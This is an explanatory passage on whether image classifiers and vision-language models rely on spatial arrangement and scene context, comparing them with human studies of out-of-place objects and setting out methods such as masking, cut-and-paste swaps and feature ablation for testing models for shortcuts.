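The index doesn't show that the networks recognize rooms by their objects. Like a probe, it measures activity that a network's answer may not depend on. Suppose a layer has two units, and the score for "living room" is twice the first unit's activity, regardless of the second's. Rearranging the furniture changes the second unit by 5, and replacing the furniture changes the first by 1. The index is (1 − 5)/(1 + 5), or −0.67, which suggests that arrangement strongly dominates, even though only replacing the furniture changes the score.

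Tang and colleagues' own results show that the index can stay almost the same when a network's answers get much worse. When they removed the walls and floor, leaving the furniture on a blank background, the index followed nearly the same course as before. But the share of pictures for which ResNet-50's top five guesses included a reasonable type of room fell from 48.3% to 8.3%. For DenseNet-161, it fell from 56.7% to 10.0%.

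The last layer is a partial exception, because it consists of the scores for the scene categories. New furniture shifted those scores more than a new arrangement did. But the index includes shifts in all 365 scores, even those of categories with no chance of being chosen, and does not measure whether the label changed.

Neither change should have altered the label, since a bedroom remains a bedroom with a different bed or with the bed against another wall. To test whether a network relies on beds, one would have to replace the bed with another kind of object. "Arrangement" in these pictures also meant only the placement of furniture, since the shape of the room stayed the same within each group. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a network recognizes a corridor by its long, narrow shape.

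Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach ...*, measured the effect on answers directly. They were also concerned that cutting up a picture damages the parts as well as moving them, and adds sharp edges that no photograph contains. So they shuffled the network's features instead of the pixels:

1. They trained a first CNN whose units each responded to a small area of the picture, from 11 to 95 pixels across in the restricted versions.
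2. They fed its output to a second CNN that could combine information from the whole picture, and trained that one to name the object.
3. They then shuffled the positions of the first network's outputs before the second network received them, and measured how much accuracy fell.

The fall was large for line drawings of objects, small for photographs of animals, and in between for ImageNet. Shuffling only between neighbouring positions did much less harm, so the damage came mainly from breaking up the larger arrangement.

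A network might fail on shuffled features only because it has never been trained on them. Farahat and colleagues therefore also trained the second network on features in a fixed shuffled order. Adding the second network had raised accuracy on all three collections when the features were in their normal positions, but with shuffled features it didn't raise accuracy on ImageNet or the animal photographs, and raised it less on the drawings. This shows that the second network had been using the features' arrangement, and that training on shuffled features could not make up for losing it.

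Shuffling affected some ImageNet classes much more than others. With the smallest areas, some classes kept 91% of their score, which combines missed examples and false alarms, while others kept only 5%. The least affected included rapeseed, brain coral and zebras, which have distinctive surfaces. The most affected included water towers and horse carts. People's results on forests and lakes suggest a similar division among scenes, but Farahat and colleagues did not test scene categories.

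### Texture, shape and newer networks

Many researchers came to describe CNNs as biased towards texture because standard networks tended to label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the test images had texture across the background as well as on the object. This gave texture an advantage in any network that pools evidence across the picture. People in the original experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

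Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from pictures of 16 kinds of object and measured how much accuracy 20 people and a range of networks kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 × 6 grid it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that this network depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, which the finer grid breaks up.

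The 6 × 6 pieces were about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches a BagNet needs. If an ordinary ResNet-50 worked just like a BagNet, it might have done better, although the new edges between the pieces may have hurt its performance. The same network trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65%. Because the training recipe alone made such a difference, results from older CNNs cannot be generalized to all CNNs.

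If a network stays accurate on shuffled images, it can do without spatial arrangement, but this doesn't show whether it can use arrangement when there are no other cues. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and another animal in a different order, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain exactly the same pieces, so a network can tell them apart only by how the pieces are arranged.

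A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, random guessing would get 1.2% (1/9 × 1/9) of the 72 pairs right.

| Model | Type | Pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets (three sizes) | CNNs that ignore position | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN trained on ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Vision transformer trained on labels | 23.6% |
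| DINOv2-B/14 | Vision transformer trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Vision transformer trained to match images with text | 77.8% |

BagNets did little better than guessing even though they can detect the joins between neighbouring pieces, which suggests that those joins offered few useful clues.

The labelled transformer and SigLIP have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), yet SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. A transformer can compare distant patches, but evidently doesn't always learn to. Training CNNs on pictures with altered textures, an earlier remedy for texture bias, made them favour shape in cue-conflict tests but barely improved their anagram scores. They apparently learned to rely less on texture without getting much better at detecting how parts fit together.

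Doshi and colleagues also intervened in DINOv2. When they let each patch draw only on patches up to one or two steps away, the model's anagram score collapsed, especially when they did this in the middle layers. Blocking only those nearby patches changed little, so DINOv2 was using long-range comparisons to reach its answers. Intervening gives stronger evidence than measuring the distance between patterns of activity, although this test used artificial pictures of single animals, not rooms.

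### Position in vision-language models

VLMs that answer questions add another stage where spatial arrangement can get lost. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that shuffling the visual tokens before they reach the language model has little effect on performance. The language model could still describe a picture accurately from shuffled tokens. The paper attributes this to the numbers encoding what a patch shows, which are so large that they overwhelm the signal for where it is.

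But shuffling the tokens does not remove all the model's information about position. The vision encoder has already compared the patches with one another, so a token for a mug may encode that a plate lies to its right. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by deleting the encoder's information about order, and the models became significantly worse at spatial reasoning. One of them, Pixtral, seemed to compute the order mainly in its language model, so where the order is computed depends on the model's design.

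How much models use spatial arrangement also depends on the direction. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) tested 14 VLMs, using blank images as a control. All the capable models used the image to judge left and right, but relied largely on typical arrangements to judge above and below. A model could therefore say that an extractor hood is above a stove without checking the image. The models also contained information about depth, but used it the wrong way round.

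The wording of a prompt can also affect whether spatial information influences the answer. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) altered the internal signals for an object's position and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. Prompts that asked the model to reason in words first often blocked the immediate effect, while prompts that directed the model to the picture preserved it. Even when the immediate effect was blocked, the spatial information could still affect later reasoning steps.

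All four studies used questions about where things are, which nobody can answer reliably without using arrangement. Naming a scene may not require it. Greene's classifier did no better when it was given the quarter of the picture each object was in than when it was given only a list of the objects. A VLM might therefore use position well to judge whether a mug is left of a plate, but still recognize a kitchen from a stove anywhere in the picture. Scene anagrams, in which the same pieces form a kitchen in one order and a corridor in another, would show whether it can also use arrangement to name a place.

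## When relying on context is a mistake, for people and for models

A VLM that answers that the extractor hood is above the stove, without using the picture, will usually be right. People also rely on context, and they name objects more accurately in scenes where those objects usually appear. Whether relying on context is a mistake therefore depends on whether the context still predicts the answer where it is used, and on how clearly the object is visible.

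### What an out-of-place object costs people

*The effects of contextual scenes on the identification of objects* (Palmer, 1975) found that people identified an object more accurately when it fitted a scene they had just seen.

Biederman and colleagues used line drawings to measure how much more often people miss an object in a scene when it doesn't fit its surroundings. Students were given the name of an object before each drawing. After the drawing, a dot marked one position in it, and they had to say whether the object had been there. They missed 24.9% of the objects that looked normal and 45.0% of those that broke at least one of five rules about how objects relate to their surroundings.

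Only one of these rules concerns whether the object belongs in that kind of scene. The table gives *d′*, which is zero at chance, for objects that broke a single rule. Biederman and colleagues adjusted these values for the object's size in the picture, its distance from where people were looking, and how much the surrounding lines camouflaged it.

| What was wrong | Example | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
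| Nothing | A fire hydrant on the pavement | 1.70 |
| The background shows through the object | A building visible through the hydrant | 1.77 |
| The object is unlikely in that kind of scene | A hydrant in a kitchen | 1.42 |
| Nothing supports the object | A hydrant floating in the air | 1.24 |
| The object is in the wrong position | A hydrant on top of a mailbox | 1.05 |
| The object is the wrong size | A hydrant larger than a building | 0.61 |

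Objects that were unlikely in a scene were only somewhat harder to detect than normal ones, but objects of the wrong size were much harder. Pasting objects into unusual scenes can therefore exaggerate the effect of context if their size or position is also wrong.

*Context in Object and Scene Perception* (Davenport, 2005) describes four experiments, first published by Davenport and Mary Potter in 2004, that avoided this problem. They used 28 colour photographs with one prominent object pasted into each, at a plausible size and resting on something. A zebra might stand on an African plain and a sofa in a living room, or the two might swap places. Objects that suited their scenes also came from other photographs, so both kinds of picture showed signs of editing. This matters because mismatched lighting or edges may explain some earlier reports that out-of-place objects catch the eye at once,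 as *Guidance of visual attention by semantic information in real-world scenes* points out.

Each experiment had 12 participants, who saw every picture for 80 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and typed what they had seen.

| What people named | In a fitting picture | In an ill-fitting picture | By itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 82% | 68% | 91% |
| The background | 70% | 54% | 68% |

People did best on objects with no background, perhaps because the outline was clearer. A fitting background therefore hurt their performance, but less than an ill-fitting one did. They named backgrounds about equally well with a fitting object and with no object, which suggests that the 16-point difference arose because the ill-fitting object interfered.

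Davenport (2007) found that people also named an object more accurately when it appeared with another object from the same kind of place, whether or not the background fitted.

### Seeing or guessing

Someone who has glimpsed a living room may report a sofa without having seen one. Biederman and colleagues did find more false reports of objects that were likely in a scene than of unlikely ones. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson argued that this kind of guessing could explain the whole advantage of fitting scenes. Their objection concerns the calculation of *d′*:

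$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A hit is a correct "yes", and a false alarm is a "yes" when the object is absent. According to Davenport, the 1982 experiment used one average false alarm rate for likely and unlikely objects.

Suppose people report a sofa in 80% of living rooms that have one and 40% of those that don't. In streets, they report one 60% of the time when it is there and 20% when it isn't. Calculating *d′*, a measure of sensitivity, with each scene's own false alarm rate gives 1.09 for both. People detect the sofa equally well in both scenes, but are readier to say yes in a living room. Using the average false alarm rate of 30% for both instead gives a *d′* of 1.37 for living rooms and 0.78 for streets, which wrongly suggests that people detect sofas better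 in living rooms.

Hollingworth and Henderson repeated the experiment and found an advantage for objects that fitted the scene when they averaged the rates, but not when they kept the rates separate. They also had people choose between two objects that fitted the scene equally well or equally badly, so that knowing the scene could not help. They again found no advantage and concluded that people identify objects independently of the scene.

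Biederman and colleagues had considered whether people guessed "no" whenever something at the marked position looked odd. That would have led to fewer false alarms there, but people made slightly more (by 2.7 points), which is evidence against this kind of guessing. People could still have guessed based on the name they had read beforehand, which is the kind of guessing Hollingworth and Henderson meant.

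Davenport and Potter had people type the object's name without a list to choose from. Someone who saw only a living room and guessed "sofa" would sometimes make that guess when the object was a zebra. In the main experiment on objects, this happened once in the 168 trials where the object didn't fit the scene, and Davenport and Potter compensated by taking a point off that person's score for pictures where the object did fit.

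Davenport tested whether people work out what an object is afterwards, for example by reasoning that a white blob in an arctic landscape was probably an igloo. The 16 participants saw the object and the scene separately, in masked presentations of 80 milliseconds each, with half a second of blank screen between them. If people were working out the answer afterwards, a fitting scene should still have helped despite the gap. But participants named 64% of objects correctly with a fitting scene and 63% with an ill-fitting one. A fitting scene did help when other participants saw the same objects and scenes combined in one picture.

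This is weaker evidence against guessing than it seems. Palmer found an advantage when the scene came first, and so did Brady and colleagues, who showed participants a photograph for half a second before the object. Showing the scene and object separately therefore does not always remove the effect. Davenport's scenes may have appeared too briefly to create a lasting expectation, and participants who only had to name the object could ignore the scenes.

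Davenport also questioned the forced-choice results, because an out-of-place object was always the one people had to identify, and the same objects and scenes were repeated many times. A later forced-choice experiment, in which both options again fitted the scene equally well, did find that people identified objects better in scenes where they belonged. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) replicated this advantage when people named objects in their own words.

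The effect is therefore real, but its timing is uncertain. Eye movements provide some evidence that it occurs late. In a 1990 experiment that Davenport reviews, people looked longer at out-of-place objects only after they had looked at several other parts of the scene.

Davenport prefers a predictive account, in which expectations influence how viewers interpret an image before they are aware of it. The visual system needs less evidence to identify an object in a farmyard as a pig than as an igloo, because pigs are more likely there. Someone guessing deliberately would use the same probabilities, but later. If those probabilities are right, the guess is as accurate as the perception, so whether relying on context is a mistake doesn't depend on whether viewers are predicting or guessing.

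### When the odds are worth using

Suppose cows outnumber camels 19 to 1 on grass, and a viewer gets a poor look at an animal there. Its shape favours a camel by 5 to 1, meaning that camels look like this five times as often as cows do. If an animal's shape doesn't depend on what it is standing on, the two odds multiply, as they did for the waterbird on land:

$$\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid \text{shape, grass})}{P(\text{camel} \mid \text{shape, grass})} = \frac{P(\text{cow} \mid \text{grass})}{P(\text{camel} \mid \text{grass})} \times \frac{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{cow})}{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{camel})} = \frac{19}{1} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{19}{5}$$

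The best answer is "cow", with a probability of 19/24, or 0.79, even though about one in five animals that look like this will be camels.

Now take the viewer to a region where the two animals are equally common on grass. The odds become 1/1 × 1/5, so the animal is a camel with a probability of 5/6. A viewer who keeps the old odds will still answer "cow" and will be wrong five times out of six, because grass has become a spurious cue. In symbols, a cue *c* is spurious for an answer *y* when

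$$P_{\text{training}}(y \mid c) \neq P_{\text{use}}(y \mid c)$$

and the difference is large enough to matter.

Context can also mislead where the odds haven't changed, if the viewer gives it too much weight. Suppose the animal is close and in full view, so its shape now favours a camel by 1,000 to 1. Even with 19 cows to every camel, the odds are about 53 to 1 for a camel, so answering "cow" would be a mistake. A system could make that mistake by counting the same evidence several times. If grass, a fence and a barn always appear together, their combined presence favours a cow by 19 to 1. Treating them as three independent cues gives 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the clear view of the camel.

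Relying on context is sound when the viewer uses odds that are right for the place and weighs them correctly against the evidence from the object. The best answer also depends on how much harm each error does. With odds of 19 to 5 for a cow, "camel" would be the better answer if mistaking a camel for a cow did four times as much harm as the reverse.

Context is most useful when the object is hard to make out. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a keyboard in a low-quality image, which is hard to identify until one sees the monitor and mouse on the same desk. A wrong answer about an unusual picture does not necessarily show that a viewer used context badly, because the object may have been so unclear that the wrong answer was the best guess.

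### Asking models about unexpected objects

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on objects that appear in unexpected places and on expected objects that are missing. In one example, GPT-5 found the computer mouse in a picture of an office but missed a prominent train. In another, it correctly answered that a baseball field had no car but reported a ball that wasn't there. Li and colleagues' explanation for such errors is similar to the one based on odds. When the region containing the object gives weak evidence, the model answers according to what the rest of the picture leads it to expect.

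They began with 50 ordinary questions from POPE, an existing test that asks whether an object is in a picture. For half, the right answer was yes. They kept the pictures and the right answers but asked about different objects. For the picture of the baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a bat, and both were there. For a picture of a cow in a field, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, and neither was there. They later built a benchmark of 2,000 such questions. The table gives accuracy on all three sets, where guessing would score 50%.

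| Model | 50 ordinary questions | 50 incongruent questions | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96% | 58% | 75% |
| InternVL3-9B | 96% | 56% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 60% | 79% |

The drop of about 40 points is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 questions. But the same models did much better on the full benchmark, so the hand-picked questions were probably harder than most incongruent ones. Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest of the 18 VLMs on the full benchmark, with 79.55 out of 100 on a combined measure of missed and invented objects, followed by GPT-5 with 78.61. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them.

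Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the drop, since the pictures were the same. However, the objects in the questions were different, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or more hidden than the bat. A model that reports a sheep may have mistaken the cow for one because the two animals look alike, not because of the field.

Size is a particular concern in the full benchmark. For the 1,000 questions with the answer "yes", Li and colleagues used only the smaller objects in each picture. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the picture, and kept the small ones that it thought would be absent. To check the effect of size, they compared how often models found objects of similar size in POPE and in their own benchmark, ORIC-Bench:

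| Size of the object | GPT-5, POPE | GPT-5, ORIC-Bench | Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | Qwen3-VL-8B, ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 67.9% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Medium | 88.5% | 71.7% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Large | 94.3% | 84.3% | 96.4% | 85.2% |

Unexpected objects were harder to find in every size group, by 10 to 17 points. This is better evidence that context matters than the 40-point drop, although objects in the same size group can still differ in how visible they are.

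For the questions with the answer "no", Li and colleagues used CLIP to pick absent objects that would fit a similar picture. Some systems did poorly on these. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a program that finds objects from their names, correctly judged 85.5% of randomly chosen absent objects to be absent, but only 53.1% of those chosen with CLIP.

The correct answer in the benchmark is "yes" for unexpected objects and "no" for expected ones, so a model that relied only on context would score close to zero. Scores near 80% mean that the better models usually rely on what is in the picture. When they fail, the benchmark doesn't show whether they made a reasonable guess about an unclear object or ignored clear evidence. Misses on large objects come closest to showing that they ignored clear evidence, because large objects are usually easy to see. GPT-5 missed 15.7% of the large unexpected objects,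 compared with 5.7% of the large objects in POPE.

Extra training reduced how often a model reported absent objects more than how often it missed unexpected ones. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions, rewarding it for correct answers in the right format, and raised its combined score from 79.55 to 82.79. The trained model reported 10.2% of the absent objects, down from 15.3%, and missed 24.1% of the unexpected ones, down from 25.5%. Prompting the original model to reason step by step lowered its combined score to 78.46.

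Training a model on questions where context always misleads could teach it to ignore context even when context would help. The trained model did not get worse on two other tests, AMBER and HallusionBench, but neither focuses on blurred or half-hidden objects, where this problem would be most likely to appear.

### Naming objects that don't belong

A yes-or-no question gives the model the object's name. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) instead asked six VLMs to name the object in a marked part of a picture. They used an image generator to edit photographs of everyday scenes, replacing one object with another of similar real-life size. For example, they replaced a laptop on an office desk with a large piece of ham. They rated each new object's fit by how closely its name was related to the scene's name.

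On average, the models named about 80% of the original objects correctly. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the generator replaced an object with a different kind of object that fitted the scene well, and to about 40% when the new object fitted moderately or badly. The editing itself did not cause the drop, because the models did as well as on the originals when the generator replaced an object with another of the same kind, such as one laptop with another.

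Most of that decline cannot be due to objects being out of place, because accuracy also fell by 30 points for objects that belonged in the scene. The replacements may have been less familiar to the models than laptops and other common objects, or harder for the generator to draw. The remaining 10 points are a better estimate of the effect of context. Merlo and colleagues also found an effect of fit in VISIONS, a collection of indoor photographs in which the out-of-place objects were physically present.

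They then covered parts of the pictures with visual noise. When the noise hid the surroundings, the models named badly fitting objects more accurately, and their accuracy rose as the noise increased. For most other objects, accuracy was highest with moderate noise. Some of the improvement probably came from making the marked object stand out, but that would help with every kind of object. The further gain for badly fitting objects suggests that the surroundings had been misleading the models.

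Noise on the object had the opposite effect. At a moderate level, the models still named about half of the original objects but almost none of the replacements, even those that fitted the scene well. When noise makes an object on an office desk hard to recognize, the models seem to answer with something typical, such as "laptop". That is a reasonable guess in an ordinary office, but it is wrong when someone has deliberately put something else there.

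### Comparing people with models

In Davenport and Potter's experiment, people scored 14 points lower on objects that didn't fit the scene, while the VLMs scored about 10 points lower on badly fitting replacements than on well-fitting ones. This doesn't show that people depend on context more, because the two experiments used different pictures, and people saw each picture for only 80 milliseconds before a mask appeared, while the models could process the whole picture without interruption. With more time, people would probably recognize nearly all of the objects, since Davenport and Potter chose ones that people named consistently after half a second.

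ORIC doesn't provide a comparison with brief human viewing either. Li and colleagues had people label 200 of the questions, but they used the labels as a second answer key and did not test what people could see at a glance.

Merlo and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Junker and Zarrieß that comes closer to comparing people and models directly. It placed tangrams, which are ambiguous figures made from simple geometric pieces, in different scenes. The scene influenced how VLMs described the figures, but it influenced people's descriptions more. Context should matter when a shape is ambiguous, so models may rely on it too little in those cases, even if they rely on it too much when an object is clear.

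Two systems can be equally affected by context for different reasons. Collet, Fize and VanRullen (2015), in *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, had 15 people and two macaque monkeys judge whether pictures shown for 50 milliseconds contained an animal. With photographs as backgrounds, both species benefited to a similar degree when animals appeared in natural scenes and objects in man-made ones. Other backgrounds were noise with the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail as natural or man-made scenes, but no recognizable place. The monkeys still benefited when these backgrounds matched, but in people the benefit disappeared or even reversed. Similarly, a VLM could lose as much accuracy as people do when a toaster appears in a bathroom, but because of the colour of the tiles rather than the kind of room.

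## How to test a model for shortcuts

To find out whether a model misses toasters in bathrooms because of the tiles, a tester has to change the tiles and leave everything else alone. This is harder than it sounds, because almost any change to a photograph also makes it look edited, and a model may react to the editing. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Write down what the label means and where people will use the model, since both affect whether a cue is spurious.
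2. List the cues that could lead to the right answer. Count how often each one accompanies the label in the training data and in the place of use.
3. Change one suspected cue at a time, with a control for the editing.
4. Measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue.
5. Search the model for cues missing from the list, and test those in the same way.

### Removing a cue without adding another

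The simplest test is to cover the suspected cue and see whether the model's prediction changes. Testers often fill the covered area with black or grey, assuming that a blank patch gives the model no information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this assumption fails for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When they blacked out random squares in a photograph of a flatworm, the network classified it as a crossword puzzle. With half of each picture blacked out, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and cartons. Even with a quarter covered, its predictions had little to do with what was still visible.

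A tester can delete image patches from a vision transformer's input instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small transformer usually kept its answer or switched to a related one. A CNN cannot process an image with missing patches, so a tester has to mask them instead. Retraining one CNN, a ResNet-50, on images with half their patches blacked out made it much less sensitive to the masks, but a retrained network may use different cues from the original.

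Transformers have the same trouble as CNNs if the tester paints over the patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe one that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. It switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer *c* on masked pictures, $q(c)$, and on clean ones, $p(c)$:

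$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q(c)\,\log_2 \frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

A model that answers "tumour" for half of the clean scans but only a fifth of the masked ones has a bias of 0.28 bits. The bias is zero when the proportions stay the same, even if masking changes many individual answers in ways that cancel out.

Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias with a small linear correction to the model's output scores, fitted so that its predictions on masked pictures match those on clean ones. This often worked as well as retraining. But it could hide some of the model's reliance on a shortcut, because it pushes predictions back towards the original ones even when the mask covered the cue that the model relied on.

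Filling the gap with realistic content from an image generator avoids blank patches but can add artifacts. Whatever the filling, the tester should also cover an equally large area that contains no suspected cue. If covering the tiles lowers accuracy by 15 points and covering the same amount of ceiling lowers it by 11, only about 4 points are due to what the tiles show. Even if the answer doesn't change, the model may normally rely on the tiles and have used the bath instead when they were covered.

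### A two-by-two swap

A swap leaves no gap in the picture. Suppose a tester cuts toasters out of kitchen photographs and hairdryers out of bathroom photographs, and pastes both onto fresh kitchens and fresh bathrooms. The model then names each object from a long list of household things. With 200 pictures per combination, the (invented) accuracies are:

| Object | Original photograph | Pasted onto a fresh kitchen | Pasted onto a fresh bathroom |
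|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 94% | 86% | 70% |
| Hairdryer | 92% | 74% | 82% |

The originals average 93%, and the objects in the wrong kind of room average 72%. It is tempting to blame the background for all 21 points. But the toasters in fresh kitchens and the hairdryers in fresh bathrooms are a control, because the tester cut and pasted them too and only the kind of room stayed the same. They average 84%, which splits the drop in two:

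$$\underbrace{93 - 72}_{\text{total: } 21} \;=\; \underbrace{93 - 84}_{\text{editing: } 9} \;+\; \underbrace{84 - 72}_{\text{background: } 12}$$

Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of control in ImageNet-9.

The test also needs the second object. With toasters alone, the background effect would look like 16 points (86 − 70), and with hairdryers alone, 8 points (82 − 74). These estimates differ because bathrooms are harder in this example, perhaps due to mirrors and glare. Accuracy on the two objects averages 76% in bathrooms and 80% in kitchens. That 4-point difference widens the toaster's gap and narrows the hairdryer's, so it cancels when the tester averages the two gaps.

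The 12 points are an estimate, and with 200 separate pictures per combination, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18. The split also assumes that pasting does the same damage in both kinds of room, which may be wrong if, say, a toaster lit by a warm kitchen lamp looks odder against white tiles. Objects need a plausible size and something to rest on, or the test will measure more than the effect of context.

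A model's wrong answers can suggest why it failed. If it labels toasters in bathrooms "soap dispenser", it is probably relying on what bathrooms usually contain. If it labels them "suitcase", it may just be failing to recognize the object. Neither result shows which part of the bathroom influenced the answer. To test the tiles, for example, the tester has to change only them and keep the rest of the room the same.

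When the label is the scene itself, a tester can use a watermark as the spurious cue instead of the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a suitable score. The tester takes pictures that the model doesn't label "kitchen", adds the watermark and counts how many the model then labels "kitchen". If 400 of 500 change, the score is 0.80. Adding a different logo of the same size would be a sensible control. A high score shows that the watermark is enough to change the model's answer, but a low score is less informative because the watermark might still decide the answer when a picture is unclear.

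### Accuracy on the worst-served group

Average accuracy can hide a large background effect. If 95% of the toasters a model is shown are in kitchens, where its accuracy is 86%, and the rest are in bathrooms, where its accuracy is 70%, its average accuracy is 0.95 × 86 + 0.05 × 70, or 85.2%. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, would be 70%.

This measures how badly the model can perform for users, but doesn't explain why. Part of the toaster's 16-point disadvantage arose because both objects are harder to recognize in bathrooms. Testers also have to define the groups in advance, which requires knowing the cue.

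Reporting the lowest score among many small groups makes any model look worse than it is. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of ten groups, and the tester has 50 pictures per group. Chance variation alone will put the lowest score at about 71% on average. The tester can avoid this by using half of the pictures to find the worst group and the other half to measure the model's accuracy on that group.

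### Whether attribution maps reveal an unsuspected shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2022 whether attribution maps can reveal a shortcut that nobody has guessed beforehand. They planted shortcuts in networks that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class. They compared these networks with normal ones that did not rely on the cues.

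When a picture contained the tag, the maps highlighted it for networks that relied on it, but often for normal networks too. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. For dog breeds, the simplest kind of map scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that didn't. A tester who saw the tag highlighted would have wrongly concluded that the normal networks relied on it too. The maps were also unreliable for the blurred background, which has no obvious outline to highlight.

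A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without it. The maps for those pictures did differ between the two kinds of network, but a tester usually has just one model and nothing to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues tested what people could do with these tools by asking 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed network. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and only some were aware of possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings of a network that relied on a spurious cue, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

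| What participants saw | Unaware of possible cues | Aware of possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network's answers | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| A test of the network's sensitivity to named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who knew about the cues and saw the concept test rejected the network. A score of 3 doesn't count as detection, because people who saw influential training pictures also gave a normal network a 3.

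*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective even for unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. The 2022 experiments show that a highlighted watermark doesn't prove the model relies on it, but they used small or older CNNs, so they can't establish that every later method fails. A tester who suspects a model is using a watermark should make maps of pictures that contain it, compare them with maps from a model known to ignore it, and then change the watermark to see whether the answer changes.

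Agarwal and colleagues checked their maps by destroying the regions ranked highest, but this check can cause the same artifacts as covering a suspected cue. Jain and colleagues tested it on maps from LIME, which also works by covering regions. Blacking out the squares ranked highest by random maps changed the ResNet-50's answers about as fast as using its own maps, but when patches were deleted from the transformer's input, using its own maps changed the answers clearly faster than using random ones.

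### Switching off features inside the model

Ablation leaves the image unchanged, which avoids editing artifacts, but it can disturb the network in other ways. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) control for this in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They trained a second model to break a vision transformer's activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, and to estimate how strongly each feature affects later ones. For 50 ImageNet classes, they then replaced the activity of the ten most important features with its average value. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. When they did the same to randomly chosen features, accuracy was 66%, so the fall was not a side effect of interfering with the network.

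They used the same approach to remove a background shortcut from a CLIP model that sorts waterbirds from landbirds. They listed the features that mattered in training pictures with water backgrounds and those that mattered in pictures with land backgrounds, then ablated every feature that appeared on only one list.

| Features removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
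| Those specific to one background | 95% | 71% |
| The same number, chosen at random from highly active ones | 100% | 22% |

The random control rules out the idea that any disturbance would have helped. But both columns show birds on land, so making the model more likely to answer "waterbird" everywhere would also raise the second column and slightly lower the first. Testing landbirds on water would distinguish the two explanations, because the model should do better on them if the background's influence was removed but would do worse if it had just become more likely to answer "waterbird".

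### Asking the question without the picture

Unlike an image classifier, a VLM can take shortcuts from the wording of the question. The obvious test is to leave out the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four leading models of the time, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Their answers rarely mentioned that the image was missing, and often described one in detail.

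The percentage of its accuracy that a model keeps without images depends on how easy the questions are to guess. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without, so it keeps 75% of its accuracy. If each question has four options, random guessing scores 25%, and the model keeps (60 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 64%, of its accuracy above that level.

Benchmark questions can reveal a lot about their answers, even without the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it outscored every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

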